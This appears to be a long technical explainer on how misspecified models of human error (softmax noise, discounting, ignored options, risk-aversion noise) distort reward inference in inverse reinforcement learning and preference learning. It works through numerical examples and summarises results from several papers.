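If people's mistakes don't follow the softmax, a learner that assumes they do will infer whichever reward comes closest to reproducing their behaviour. That reward can be far from the true one, and more data usually make the learner more certain of it. If the learner instead fixes the reward and fits β, the wrong noise model distorts its estimate of β, which can then distort the next reward it infers.

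### Where the estimate settles

The measure of closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If g is the real probability of each choice and f is its probability under the learner's model, then

KL(g, f) = average of log [ g(choice) / f(choice) ]

where the average runs over the choices people really make. The divergence is zero only if f matches g exactly.

Maximum likelihood minimises this divergence even though the learner never sees g. Lecture notes from Stanford show why by splitting the average log-likelihood into two terms:

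average of log f = average of log g − KL(g, f)

The average of log g doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the parameters that make the data most probable also minimise the divergence. If some parameter setting is right, its divergence is zero and the learner finds it. If none is right, the learner finds the wrong setting with the smallest divergence.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that when the model is wrong, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may not be the true value of the quantity the analyst wants. The standard significance tests become invalid, so White derived replacements that remain valid under a wrong model. These correct the analyst's uncertainty about the limit but don't change the limit itself.

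Bayesian learners have the same problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the posterior concentrates around the candidates with the smallest KL divergence. If several candidates tie, the posterior need not converge, as Berk (1966) found in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose the café or the shop on each visit, but the learner considers only two rewards, one in which the café is worth 1 more and one in which the shop is. At β = 1, each visit multiplies the odds in favour of the reward that ranks the chosen place higher by about 2.7. After 1,000 visits, there is a better than even chance that one place is ahead by at least 20 visits, which puts the odds at about 500 million to 1, though later visits can reverse them. The learner is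 nearly always certain of one reward, even though neither describes the person better than the other.

The best-fitting reward can also misstate what people prefer overall. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers to a prompt, a, b, c and d, in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. No reward can reproduce this cycle. The average log odds across all comparisons between {a, b} and {c, d} favour {a, b}, mostly because of the 98%. The best-fitting softmax still gives {a, b} the lower average reward, because it matches how often each answer wins, and a near-unanimous result counts for much less in win rates than in log odds.

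### A reward that arrives late

Delay gives a simple example that we can work through in full. A person with β = 5 chooses between item A, worth 1 now, and item B, worth 2 when it arrives. They discount by 0.7 per step of waiting, so B is worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to them at a delay of one step and 2 × 0.7³ = 0.686 at a delay of three. The softmax gives

P(choose B, one step) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (1.4 − 1))) = 0.88

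P(choose B, three steps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (0.686 − 1))) = 0.17

An observer watches these choices but assumes that the person doesn't discount. Under that assumption the delay makes no difference, so the observer's model predicts the same share of B choices at both delays. If the two delays are equally common, the share with the smallest KL divergence is the average, 0.5265. The observer therefore concludes that

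β × (worth of B − 1) = log(0.5265 / 0.4735) = 0.106

To separate the two unknowns, the observer also offers the person a choice between A and nothing, with no delay. The person takes A 99.3% of the time, so the observer correctly infers that β = 5. Using this β, the observer still gets the wrong reward for B, 1 + 0.106/5, or about 1.02.

With a flat prior, 95% of the observer's probability lies between about 0.94 and 1.10 after 100 delayed choices, and between 1.01 and 1.03 after 10,000. The true value of 2 is outside the range from early on and becomes less probable with every batch of data.

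Whether we regard the discounting as a mistake or as part of what the person wants, B is worth 2 to them if they get it at once. A robot that could hand over either item immediately, but with a penalty of 0.1 for fetching B, would bring them A and lose them 0.9.

The inferred worth of B also depends on how often each delay occurs, even though the person's preferences stay the same. If three-quarters of the choices involve the short delay, the inferred worth is 1.17. If three-quarters involve the long delay, it is 0.88, and the observer ranks B below A.

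This observer could discover the problem by sorting the choices by delay, because the model predicts 53% at both delays but the real shares are 88% and 17%. White's paper includes formal tests for this kind of misfit. But if every choice had involved a delay of one step, a worth of 1.4 would have fitted the choices perfectly, and no test on them could have revealed the mistake.

### Moving the error into β

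Now suppose the observer knows that B is worth 2 and fits β to the delayed choices. The same equation gives β = 0.106, about a fiftieth of the true value. An observer with this β would expect the person to choose A over nothing only 53% of the time.

The low β then distorts the next reward to be inferred. Suppose the person chooses between A and a new item, C, which is worth 4 and comes after the same two delays. C is worth 2.8 to them after one step and 1.372 after three, so they choose it 99.99% and 86.5% of the time. The average is 93.3%, or log odds of 2.63. Dividing by the low β of 0.106 and adding A's worth of 1 gives C an inferred worth of about 26.

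Calibration failed here even though the person made the same kind of error in both tasks. A β of 0.11 best fits the choices about B, but inferring C's true worth requires a β of 0.88, so no single β works for both. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, the best β for short-sighted people hardly changed between rewards, though all their candidate rewards were the same size.

When a learner fits β and the reward together, the error from a wrong noise model can shift back and forth between the two estimates. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. Working has a utility of −1. The learner infers the reward for finishing and the amount of softmax noise together, assuming no hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that the reward for finishing is too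 small to justify the work. When the person finishes on day nine, the estimated reward returns almost to where it started, because the model can now explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care about finishing.

A wrong discount factor is worse than a wrong β in theory too. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a softmax learner has no general guarantee of inferring a nearly correct reward if its discount factor is even slightly wrong.

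### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested many biases in the same way. They used simulated people because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true one, and inferring a real person's reward from behaviour would require the assumptions being tested.

Each simulated person plans by repeating the Bellman update, which is the formula for optimal action values rewritten for states:

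V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Chan and colleagues create a bias by changing one part of this rule.

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with a softmax-weighted average | Random noise |
| Transition probabilities | Raise them to a power, or tilt them towards good or bad outcomes | Misjudged control over events, optimism or pessimism |
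| Reward | Compress large amounts and reweight losses | Aversion to losses |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replace it with something closer to a maximum | Caring mostly about the best moment |
| Discounting | Lower γ, stop after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The main tests used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three states each carried a reward that could take one of four values, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure came from the model of the person rather than from a poor search.

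Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 rewards has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16. One that puts most of its probability on a wrong reward, and only 1 in 1,000 on the true one, has a log loss of 6.9.

When the learner wrongly assumed softmax choice with β = 10, its log loss rose enormously, and it could do worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The choice of model mattered far more than which bias the person had. The same happened in a driving simulation.

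One of their examples is a small grid with one reward near the bottom and another at the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can see only the bottom one and goes there. The learner assumes the person considered both, so it infers that the top reward can't be much larger, even when it is.

Some of the error in the inferred reward may come from setting β to 10, which would make any learner overconfident about behaviour it can't explain. Chan and colleagues did not refit β for each bias. A lower value should have kept the learner closer to its prior, but the learner still could not have inferred that the person sees only four steps ahead.

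### Knowing the type of bias

A learner may not need an exact model of the bias. In many of the tests, Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knew the type of bias but had the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. Knowing even roughly what type of bias it was also helped. When simulated people planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, a learner that modelled them as having a low discount factor still beat the softmax learner. A learner that made the reverse mistake did too.

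The delay example is similar. If the observer knows that β is 5 and that the person discounts, but guesses a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.7, the inferred worth of B is about 1.6. A guess of 0.6 gives about 2.4. Both are much closer to the true value of 2 than the 1.02 inferred by the observer who ignored discounting. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give conditions under which a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the average error, but they also construct cases where a tiny mismatch causes a very large error.

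According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, standard preference learning with a fixed β can produce a reward model that fits artefacts of people's biases.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

Chan and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one if the learner knows the bias exactly.

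The reason is that many different rewards often lead to the same rational behaviour. As with the café, the shop and the bakery, a perfect chooser reveals only which option is better. If the learner knows β, a softmax chooser's mistakes also show how much better it is.

Systematic biases can help in the same way. In one gridworld, a rational person walks around a hole in the ice to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward elsewhere is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. The learner can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from the short-sighted person's behaviour, even though that person earns less.

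In the random MDPs, the learner did better with a biased person than with a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses. Fairly strong optimism helped most, followed by underestimating control over events so much that the person treated an 80% chance of success as about 53%.

In the driving simulation, a car must merge into a lane with two others. The learner considers four possible weights on keeping up speed, so guessing uniformly gives a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the car merged between the other two whatever the weight was, so the learner found out almost nothing and its log loss was 1.383. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a high enough weight on speed made the car leave the road to overtake. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what it would be if the learner had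 narrowed the four weights down to two.

Chan and colleagues also tried a method that estimates a single best reward. Its weights matched the true ones with a score of 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver, where 1 is a perfect match. However, they started the search at the true weights, so the first figure overstates the method's accuracy.

They suggest that people might even learn to act short-sightedly when they teach a robot. That seems premature, because the benefit depends on an exact model of the bias, and the same behaviour misleads a learner that uses the default softmax model. The finding is more encouraging for researchers who try to model people's biases, since biased behaviour contains information about the reward that a good enough model could recover.

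### Options the person never considered

Even a learner that is right about how someone chooses can be wrong about which options that person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

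Suppose the robot uses β = 1 and starts with even odds on two hypotheses: the shopper values the expensive pack by 2 more than the cheap one, or by 2 less. If the shopper compared both packs, buying the expensive one raises the odds that they prefer it to 7.4 to 1. If they saw only the expensive pack, they would have bought it under either hypothesis, so the odds should stay even. A robot that wrongly assumes they compared both reaches odds of 22,000 to 1 after five such purchases.

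Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch between a person's real options and the options the robot assumes. In four gridworlds with patches of lava, a simulated person demonstrated the best path among their real options, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and long routes. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options instead of the correct ones. A negative number means the robot earned more with the wrong options.

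| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best path of all | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Too long | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | On both lists | −0.001 |
| Too long | Only on the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | Only on the robot's list | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind, because the wrong list often left the robot's best route unchanged. The mean in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7.

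In those cases, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the person has only two paths available, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the robot's list contains that path and several shorter ones with less lava, the person appears to have chosen the worst path available. The robot concludes that they like lava and long paths. This can't happen if the robot's list also includes the worse path the person turned down.

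The results near zero occur because losses and gains cancel. When a person would give the same demonstration from either of two lists, any reward the robot loses by assuming the short list when the long one is real equals what it gains by assuming the long list when the short one is real. If both situations are equally likely, the average loss is zero. This depends on drawing the lists at random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

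They also tried a more natural mismatch, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal, because that is what "goal" normally means. The robot treats the goal as one source of reward among others, so it also considers a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. It interprets the person's long walk through lava as a rejection of that path, and loses 0.67 as a result.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards giving the robot a list with too many options rather than too few. This makes the disasters less likely, but it doesn't protect the peanut shopper, whose robot already had too many. A long list can also contain many near-copies of one path, which distort the softmax in a different way.

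### When more cautious people seem to take more risks

Economists often fit a softmax to choices between gambles to measure how much people dislike risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found that this can get the order of people wrong. One of their examples is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A standard formula gives the utility of an amount m as

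u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

where ω measures risk aversion (at ω = 1 the formula becomes log m). At ω = 0, only the average payout matters, so the gamble is better. Above about 0.19, the certain $5 is better. More risk-averse people should therefore take the gamble less often, but the softmax with β = 1 gives these probabilities:

| Risk aversion (ω) | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
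| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Above ω = 0.75, greater risk aversion raises the predicted probability of choosing the gamble. As ω grows, the formula shrinks both options' utilities and the gap between them, while the softmax noise stays the same size. At ω = 5, the person strongly dislikes the gamble by ordinary standards, but the utility gap is only 0.22, so the predicted choice is close to a coin flip.

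An analyst who sees someone take this gamble 24.5% of the time can't tell whether their ω is 0.5 or 1.15. If Ann takes it 22% of the time and Ben 33%, Ben looks bolder, but an ω of 2 would also explain his choices and would make him much more cautious than Ann. For someone who takes it only 5% of the time, the closest fit at β = 1 is an ω of 0.75, where the model's probability of taking the gamble is lowest, however much they hate risk. Changing β changes how low that probability can go, but not the ω at which it is lowest.

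Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, under the standard utility formulas, every pair of gambles that people can rank by riskiness has such a turning point, unless one gamble is better for everyone. Any independent noise added to the utilities has this effect, not just softmax noise. Multiplying the payoffs makes the problem worse under this formula, because it moves the turning point down towards the value of ω at which the two gambles are equally good.

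To fix this, they put the noise in ω itself. A person's risk aversion then varies a little from one choice to the next, and they always take whichever option is better for them at that moment. Under this model, a higher average ω always makes a person less likely to choose the riskier gamble.

They fitted both models to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. The average estimate of ω was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under the model with noise in ω. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The theory predicts this wider gap, but the experiment has no independent measure of risk aversion to show which estimates are right.

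The same reversal can occur in estimates of how much people dislike waiting, but mostly when the payoffs are far in the future. In the same experiment, the two models gave nearly identical discount rates of 0.27 and 0.26.

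## How large can the error in the reward be when the model is only slightly wrong?

In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible. The risk depends largely on how many different rewards the learner considers. If the learner only has to estimate a few numbers, a small error in the model usually leads to a small error in the reward. If it can choose any reward function, even a tiny error in the discount factor removes every useful guarantee about the inferred reward.

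### A person who is almost exactly like the model

Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true values of θ, the unknown parameters of the reward function.

The negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set. For each combination, the paper constructs a person whose choices are as close to the model as we like, in every state and under every possible reward. Even so, it puts the learner's squared error at more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. That fraction is a little too high, because when the estimate falls in the middle of its range, the true value is at most half the range away. The squared error is then at most a quarter of the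 maximum, which is still very large.

In the example, the person makes a single decision, picking a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ), so low numbers earn the most when θ is near 0 and high numbers earn the most when θ is near 1. The learner assumes softmax choice, and the person follows the same softmax unless their θ is below 0.001. In that case, they are about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval.

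Suppose the interval is around 0.99 and a trillionth wide. The person picks a number from it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence from the model is only 0.012. If the learner sees one choice, 0.99, it infers that θ is close to 1, although the true value is close to 0.

To exclude bad luck, Hong and colleagues require every observed action to be the person's most likely one. With continuous actions, such data can still be unlucky. The interval around 0.99 has by far the highest probability density, but it is so narrow that the person rarely picks from it. After 10,000 choices, the learner would have seen about six from this interval and would infer a θ close to 0. Hong and colleagues accept that their construction is adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

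### When a small error stays small

Their positive result assumes that choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

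where the average runs over the states the person visits under the true reward.

With unlimited data, the model at the true θ falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the divergence. The learner's estimate fits at least as well as the true θ but no better than perfectly, so the two differ in fit by at most the divergence. By log-concavity, a θ at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least (c/2)d². The squared distance between the true θ and the learner's estimate is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

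In this argument, only the assumed model has to be log-concave. The published proof uses a different argument and has a gap, because it treats an average over the person's real choices as a KL divergence at a reward the person doesn't have. The theorem also assumes that a learner with the right model would recover θ exactly from the data, so the bound doesn't include ordinary sampling error.

The bound is informative in simple cases. Suppose the café is worth w more than the shop, w lies between −3 and 3, and the learner assumes β = 1. Then c is about 0.045 and 2/c is about 44. If a person likes both places equally but goes to the café 52.5% of the time out of habit, their behaviour diverges from the model by 0.00125. The bound limits the error in w to 0.24, and the actual error is 0.1.

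Planning can break the log-concavity condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best only if θ is below 4 or above 6. If someone goes up, their θ could be near either end of the range, and a slight error in the model can determine which end the learner picks.

For longer tasks, the bound can also be too loose to be useful. If a person misjudges where their actions lead, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

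2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes and the true ones. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, this comes to 80. But in a task like this, the model never gives any action a probability below about exp(−21.4), so the divergence can't exceed 21.4 whatever the person believes. The bound excludes nothing until Δ falls below about 0.027. The corresponding formula for a wrong discount factor gives 40 if the person's γ is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9. Multiplying by 2/c then gives the limit on the squared error in the reward.

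### Experiments with one unknown number

The encouraging evidence therefore comes mainly from experiments. Hong and colleagues first used three small gridworlds with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, given that it was between 1 and 4. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, so they were too willing to take the dangerous route to the goal. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, a small divergence led to a small error in the goal's value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

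The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the unknown number was the landing pad's horizontal position. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft, and others had stopped training early.

Ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all of them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of a near-optimal pilot. As Hong and colleagues replaced more of that model with the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell.

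This is decent evidence that improving a poor model until it is perfect doesn't cause disastrous errors in the inferred reward along the way, at least on this path. But this path leads straight to the correct model, and researchers improving a model of real people have no such path. For example, if a person is both too optimistic and too short-sighted, the two biases may partly cancel in the inferred reward, and a model that corrects only one could make the estimate worse. Every test also had only one unknown number, with a known range.

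### When any reward function is possible

Skalse and Abate drop that restriction. Their learner knows the person's full policy and may infer any reward function that fits it. They say that a model tolerates an error only if every reward that fits leads to the right answer, whatever the true reward is. The right answer can mean the correct optimal policies or, more strictly, the correct ranking of all policies.

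| Assumed model | Optimal policies are right if | Full ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over optimal values | In every state, the actions the person takes most often are exactly the optimal ones | Only β is wrong |
| Softmax over soft values | No simple condition | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |
| Perfect choice | The model has no error | Almost never, even if the model has no error |

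The first condition in the table is fairly easy to meet, although it also requires the person to take every action sometimes. Suppose the café is worth 3, the shop 2 and the bakery 0. A person goes to the best place 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time, however bad they are. A learner that wrongly assumes softmax choice with β = 1 still ranks the café first, by 1.1. But it also infers that the shop and the bakery are equally good, so its full ranking is wrong. If the café closed, its estimates would give no reason to choose the shop over the bakery.

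Systematic biases can easily violate the condition. Alice eats donuts most evenings although she prefers the vegetarian café, so the softmax learner gets even her favourite wrong. A person who values variety in the way the soft version assumes can also violate the condition if they usually choose the food court when the café is the best single option.

A model tolerates errors only in details of behaviour that don't affect the answer. The softmax learner uses exact choice probabilities, but the optimal policy depends only on which action is most frequent, so the probabilities can be wrong as long as the most frequent action stays the same. A learner that assumes perfect choice uses only the set of best actions in each state, and any change to that set changes the answer, so it tolerates no errors.

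### Why a tiny error in the discount factor matters

None of the standard models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. This is because potential shaping adds rewards that cancel out only at one particular discount factor.

Suppose a person has a discount factor of γ = 0.90 and doesn't care about the park, while the learner assumes γ = 0.89. One reward that fits their behaviour gives them nothing for visiting the park. Another gives them 2,670 for entering and takes away 3,000 when they leave. If they leave one step after entering, the learner discounts the loss to 0.89 × 3,000 = 2,670, so the visit appears neutral. With the person's real discount factor, the loss is 2,700. If the learner picks the second reward, it therefore penalises every one-step visit by 30, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. If the error in γ were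 ten times smaller, amounts ten times larger would produce the same penalty.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose the learner believes a bus comes 50% of the time, but it comes 51% of the time. A reward of 1,000 if the bus comes and −1,000 if it doesn't averages zero under the learner's belief, so it fits someone who is indifferent to waiting. Under the true probabilities, the same reward makes waiting worth 20.

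A learner that avoided such rewards by always choosing the simplest one that fits would be wrong about anyone whose true reward did contain the large offsetting amounts. Skalse and Abate prove that whether a model tolerates an error, in their exact sense, doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the rewards that fit. Assumptions about the person's reward don't help either unless the learner also excludes the misleading alternatives, because every true reward has alternatives like the one in the park example.

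### Measuring how wrong a reward is

These results require the optimal policies or the ranking to be exactly right, so a small error in the discount factor might still cause only a small loss. To check this, Skalse and Abate needed a measure of distance between rewards. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't work well. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing its ranking of policies. And a reward that makes the café worth 0.001 more than the shop is very close to one that makes it worth 0.001 less, even though they rank the two places in opposite orders.

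Skalse and Abate therefore use STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics. These first remove differences between two rewards that come only from shaping or from redistributing reward across next states. They then scale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. In the version Skalse and Abate use most, a distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies the same way, and 1 is the largest possible distance. They prove that worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, is low if and only if the STARC distance is small.

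On this scale, a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities has no guarantee of a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment where actions never affect what happens next.

Skalse and Abate also show that arbitrarily small changes in a person's policy can lead to very large STARC distances, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. This result is less worrying than the ones for discounting and transitions. At β = 1, someone who values the café 0.001 more than the shop chooses it 50.025% of the time, so a tiny change in their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. The learner would then lose all of the available reward, which is only 0.001. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on rewards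 close to zero, which a learner could exclude by setting a minimum size. The results for discounting and transitions don't rely on such rewards.

Shaping and redistribution also limit how well a learned reward transfers to a new environment, even when the model of the person is exactly right. Skalse and Abate prove that a slight change to the environment, in a single state, can raise the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards to its maximum of 1.

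### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Hong and colleagues found small errors in the discount factor harmless because their gridworld learner could not represent the misleading rewards. Its only unknown was the value of the goal. A wrong discount factor could raise or lower that value, but it could not produce large amounts that cancel out, as they do in the park example. Similarly, in the delayed-reward example, once the observer allows for discounting, a slightly wrong factor only shifts the inferred value of item B.

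Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier work for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, for measuring error as the distance between parameters, and for relying on a log-concavity condition whose realism is unclear. The criticism of parameter distance matters less in the gridworld, because the waypoint's known value of 1 fixes the scale. Even there, a small error in the parameter doesn't guarantee a small loss. Inferring that the goal is worth 2.6 instead of 3 causes no loss if the goal remains the better destination, but a large one if it makes a robot stop at the waypoint.

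The assumptions of Hong and colleagues suit a learner that already knows what matters to the person and only has to find the trade-off. For example, a delivery robot might need to know how many extra minutes its owner would accept to avoid a busy road. Skalse and Abate's assumptions suit a learner that represents the reward with a separate number for each state or a flexible neural network, especially if it will use the reward somewhere new. They also suit anyone who wants to know what a person values, because predicting behaviour well doesn't rule out misleading alternative rewards.

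Skalse and Abate argue that most of their results still hold when the set of rewards is restricted. That must depend on the restriction, because no two candidate rewards in the one-number gridworld differ by shaping. Both groups agree that using a learned reward in a new environment is dangerous. Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward's parameters because they could not bound the loss without knowing where the reward would be used. Some environments magnify even a small difference between two rewards.

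A 2026 result from Villin and colleagues addresses some of the cases between these two. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the total size of the weights is limited. The learner watches an expert in several environments. The expert makes softmax choices over soft values but acts on slightly wrong weights, as someone who misunderstood the task might. The loss from using the learned reward then has two parts. One shrinks as the learner sees more demonstrations, and the other is proportional to what the expert loses by acting on the wrong weights. A slightly mistaken expert therefore makes the learned reward only slightly worse in every environment where the learner can request demonstrations. Other environments add a further loss if behaviour there depends on features of the reward that none of the demonstrations could reveal.

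The theorem applies only if a single set of wrong weights explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, which excludes many systematic biases. In the delayed-reward example, no single value for item B explains the person's choices at both delays.

The wrong weights must also be extremely close to the true ones. For a task of 100 steps with the noise level in Villin and colleagues' experiments, the proof allows a distance of only about 0.000005 in the directions that behaviour can reveal, while the full list of weights can have a length of up to 1. Larger errors may well be harmless in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and the experts in the main experiments follow the assumed model exactly.

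## Can the way people err be learned along with what they want?

A learner can infer a person's biases along with their reward, but not from behaviour alone. Any behaviour fits many combinations of reward and biases, so the learner also needs information or an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

### Why a good fit proves little

If Alice eats donuts most evenings, a softmax can match her choices exactly by giving donuts a higher reward than the café, even if the real cause is temptation. A softmax can match any policy that gives every action some probability if each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "trivial estimator". So if the reward is unrestricted, behaviour can never rule out the softmax.

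The observer can test a noise model only if something limits what the reward can be. In the earlier example, item B arrived after one step or three, and the observer could have noticed that the noise model was wrong because B had to have the same reward at both delays. If the observer instead allows a separate reward for each delay, rewards of 1.4 after one step and 0.686 after three reproduce the person's choices perfectly, and the observer attributes the person's impatience to the reward.

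Such a reward can still be useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the log-probability reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies if the softmax model is correct and the environment and discount factor stay the same.

### Many explanations for one person

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. They suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to find a pair that produces this policy:

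p(R) = the person's policy

A planner that ignores the reward and always returns the person's policy satisfies this equation for every reward function, so the policy doesn't rule out any of them.

This leads to a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method does well without assumptions. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, there is some possible reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible. Suppose it must pick the café or the shop, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. Flipping a coin limits the machine's expected loss to 1, and it can't guarantee a lower one whatever it learns from the person's behaviour.

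Everitt and others had already proved a theorem of this kind for corrupted reward signals. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, saw little new in this part and thought the important result was the next one, that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They give three absurd pairs of planner and reward function that fit any fixed policy. In a simple example, Alice always eats donuts.

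| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and eats donuts anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option |

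These pairs are simple because each can be built by adding a few lines to the shortest program for any pair that fits. The first few lines run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and each addition takes 100, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

The same behaviour also results if the sign of every reward in the true pair is reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning. The program for this second pair is barely longer, but the inferred reward is the opposite of what the person wants, so a machine that maximised it would do the person as much harm as possible.

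### How strong is the argument?

The argument depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the program for the true pair could be a single "0" while every other pair takes millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if the conversions between pairs add at most c bits, where c is small enough to seem sensible. The reviewer of an earlier draft expected the central claim to hold but wanted an upper limit on constants like this one. The number of possible programs doubles with each bit, so if the constant is large, many pairs could be within that many bits of the simplest one.

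Small differences in program length can also matter a lot. A standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so if the mirror image takes ten more bits than the true pair, the prior favours the true pair by about 1,000 to 1. In a language where the true pair takes ten more bits, the same prior favours the mirror image. There is no good reason to let the choice of language determine what we conclude Alice wants.

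Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that this is more information than the policy contains.

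That doesn't establish the conjecture. A program that computes a million digits of π from a formula is far shorter than the list of digits, even though the formula is more informative. Similarly, wants and biases might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour if they really produce it. Even then, the mirror image would remain a problem.

Simple fixes to the complexity measure don't work well. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, while penalising only complex planners favours the greedy ones. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three pairs but still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others. Counting running time doesn't help either, since the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy.

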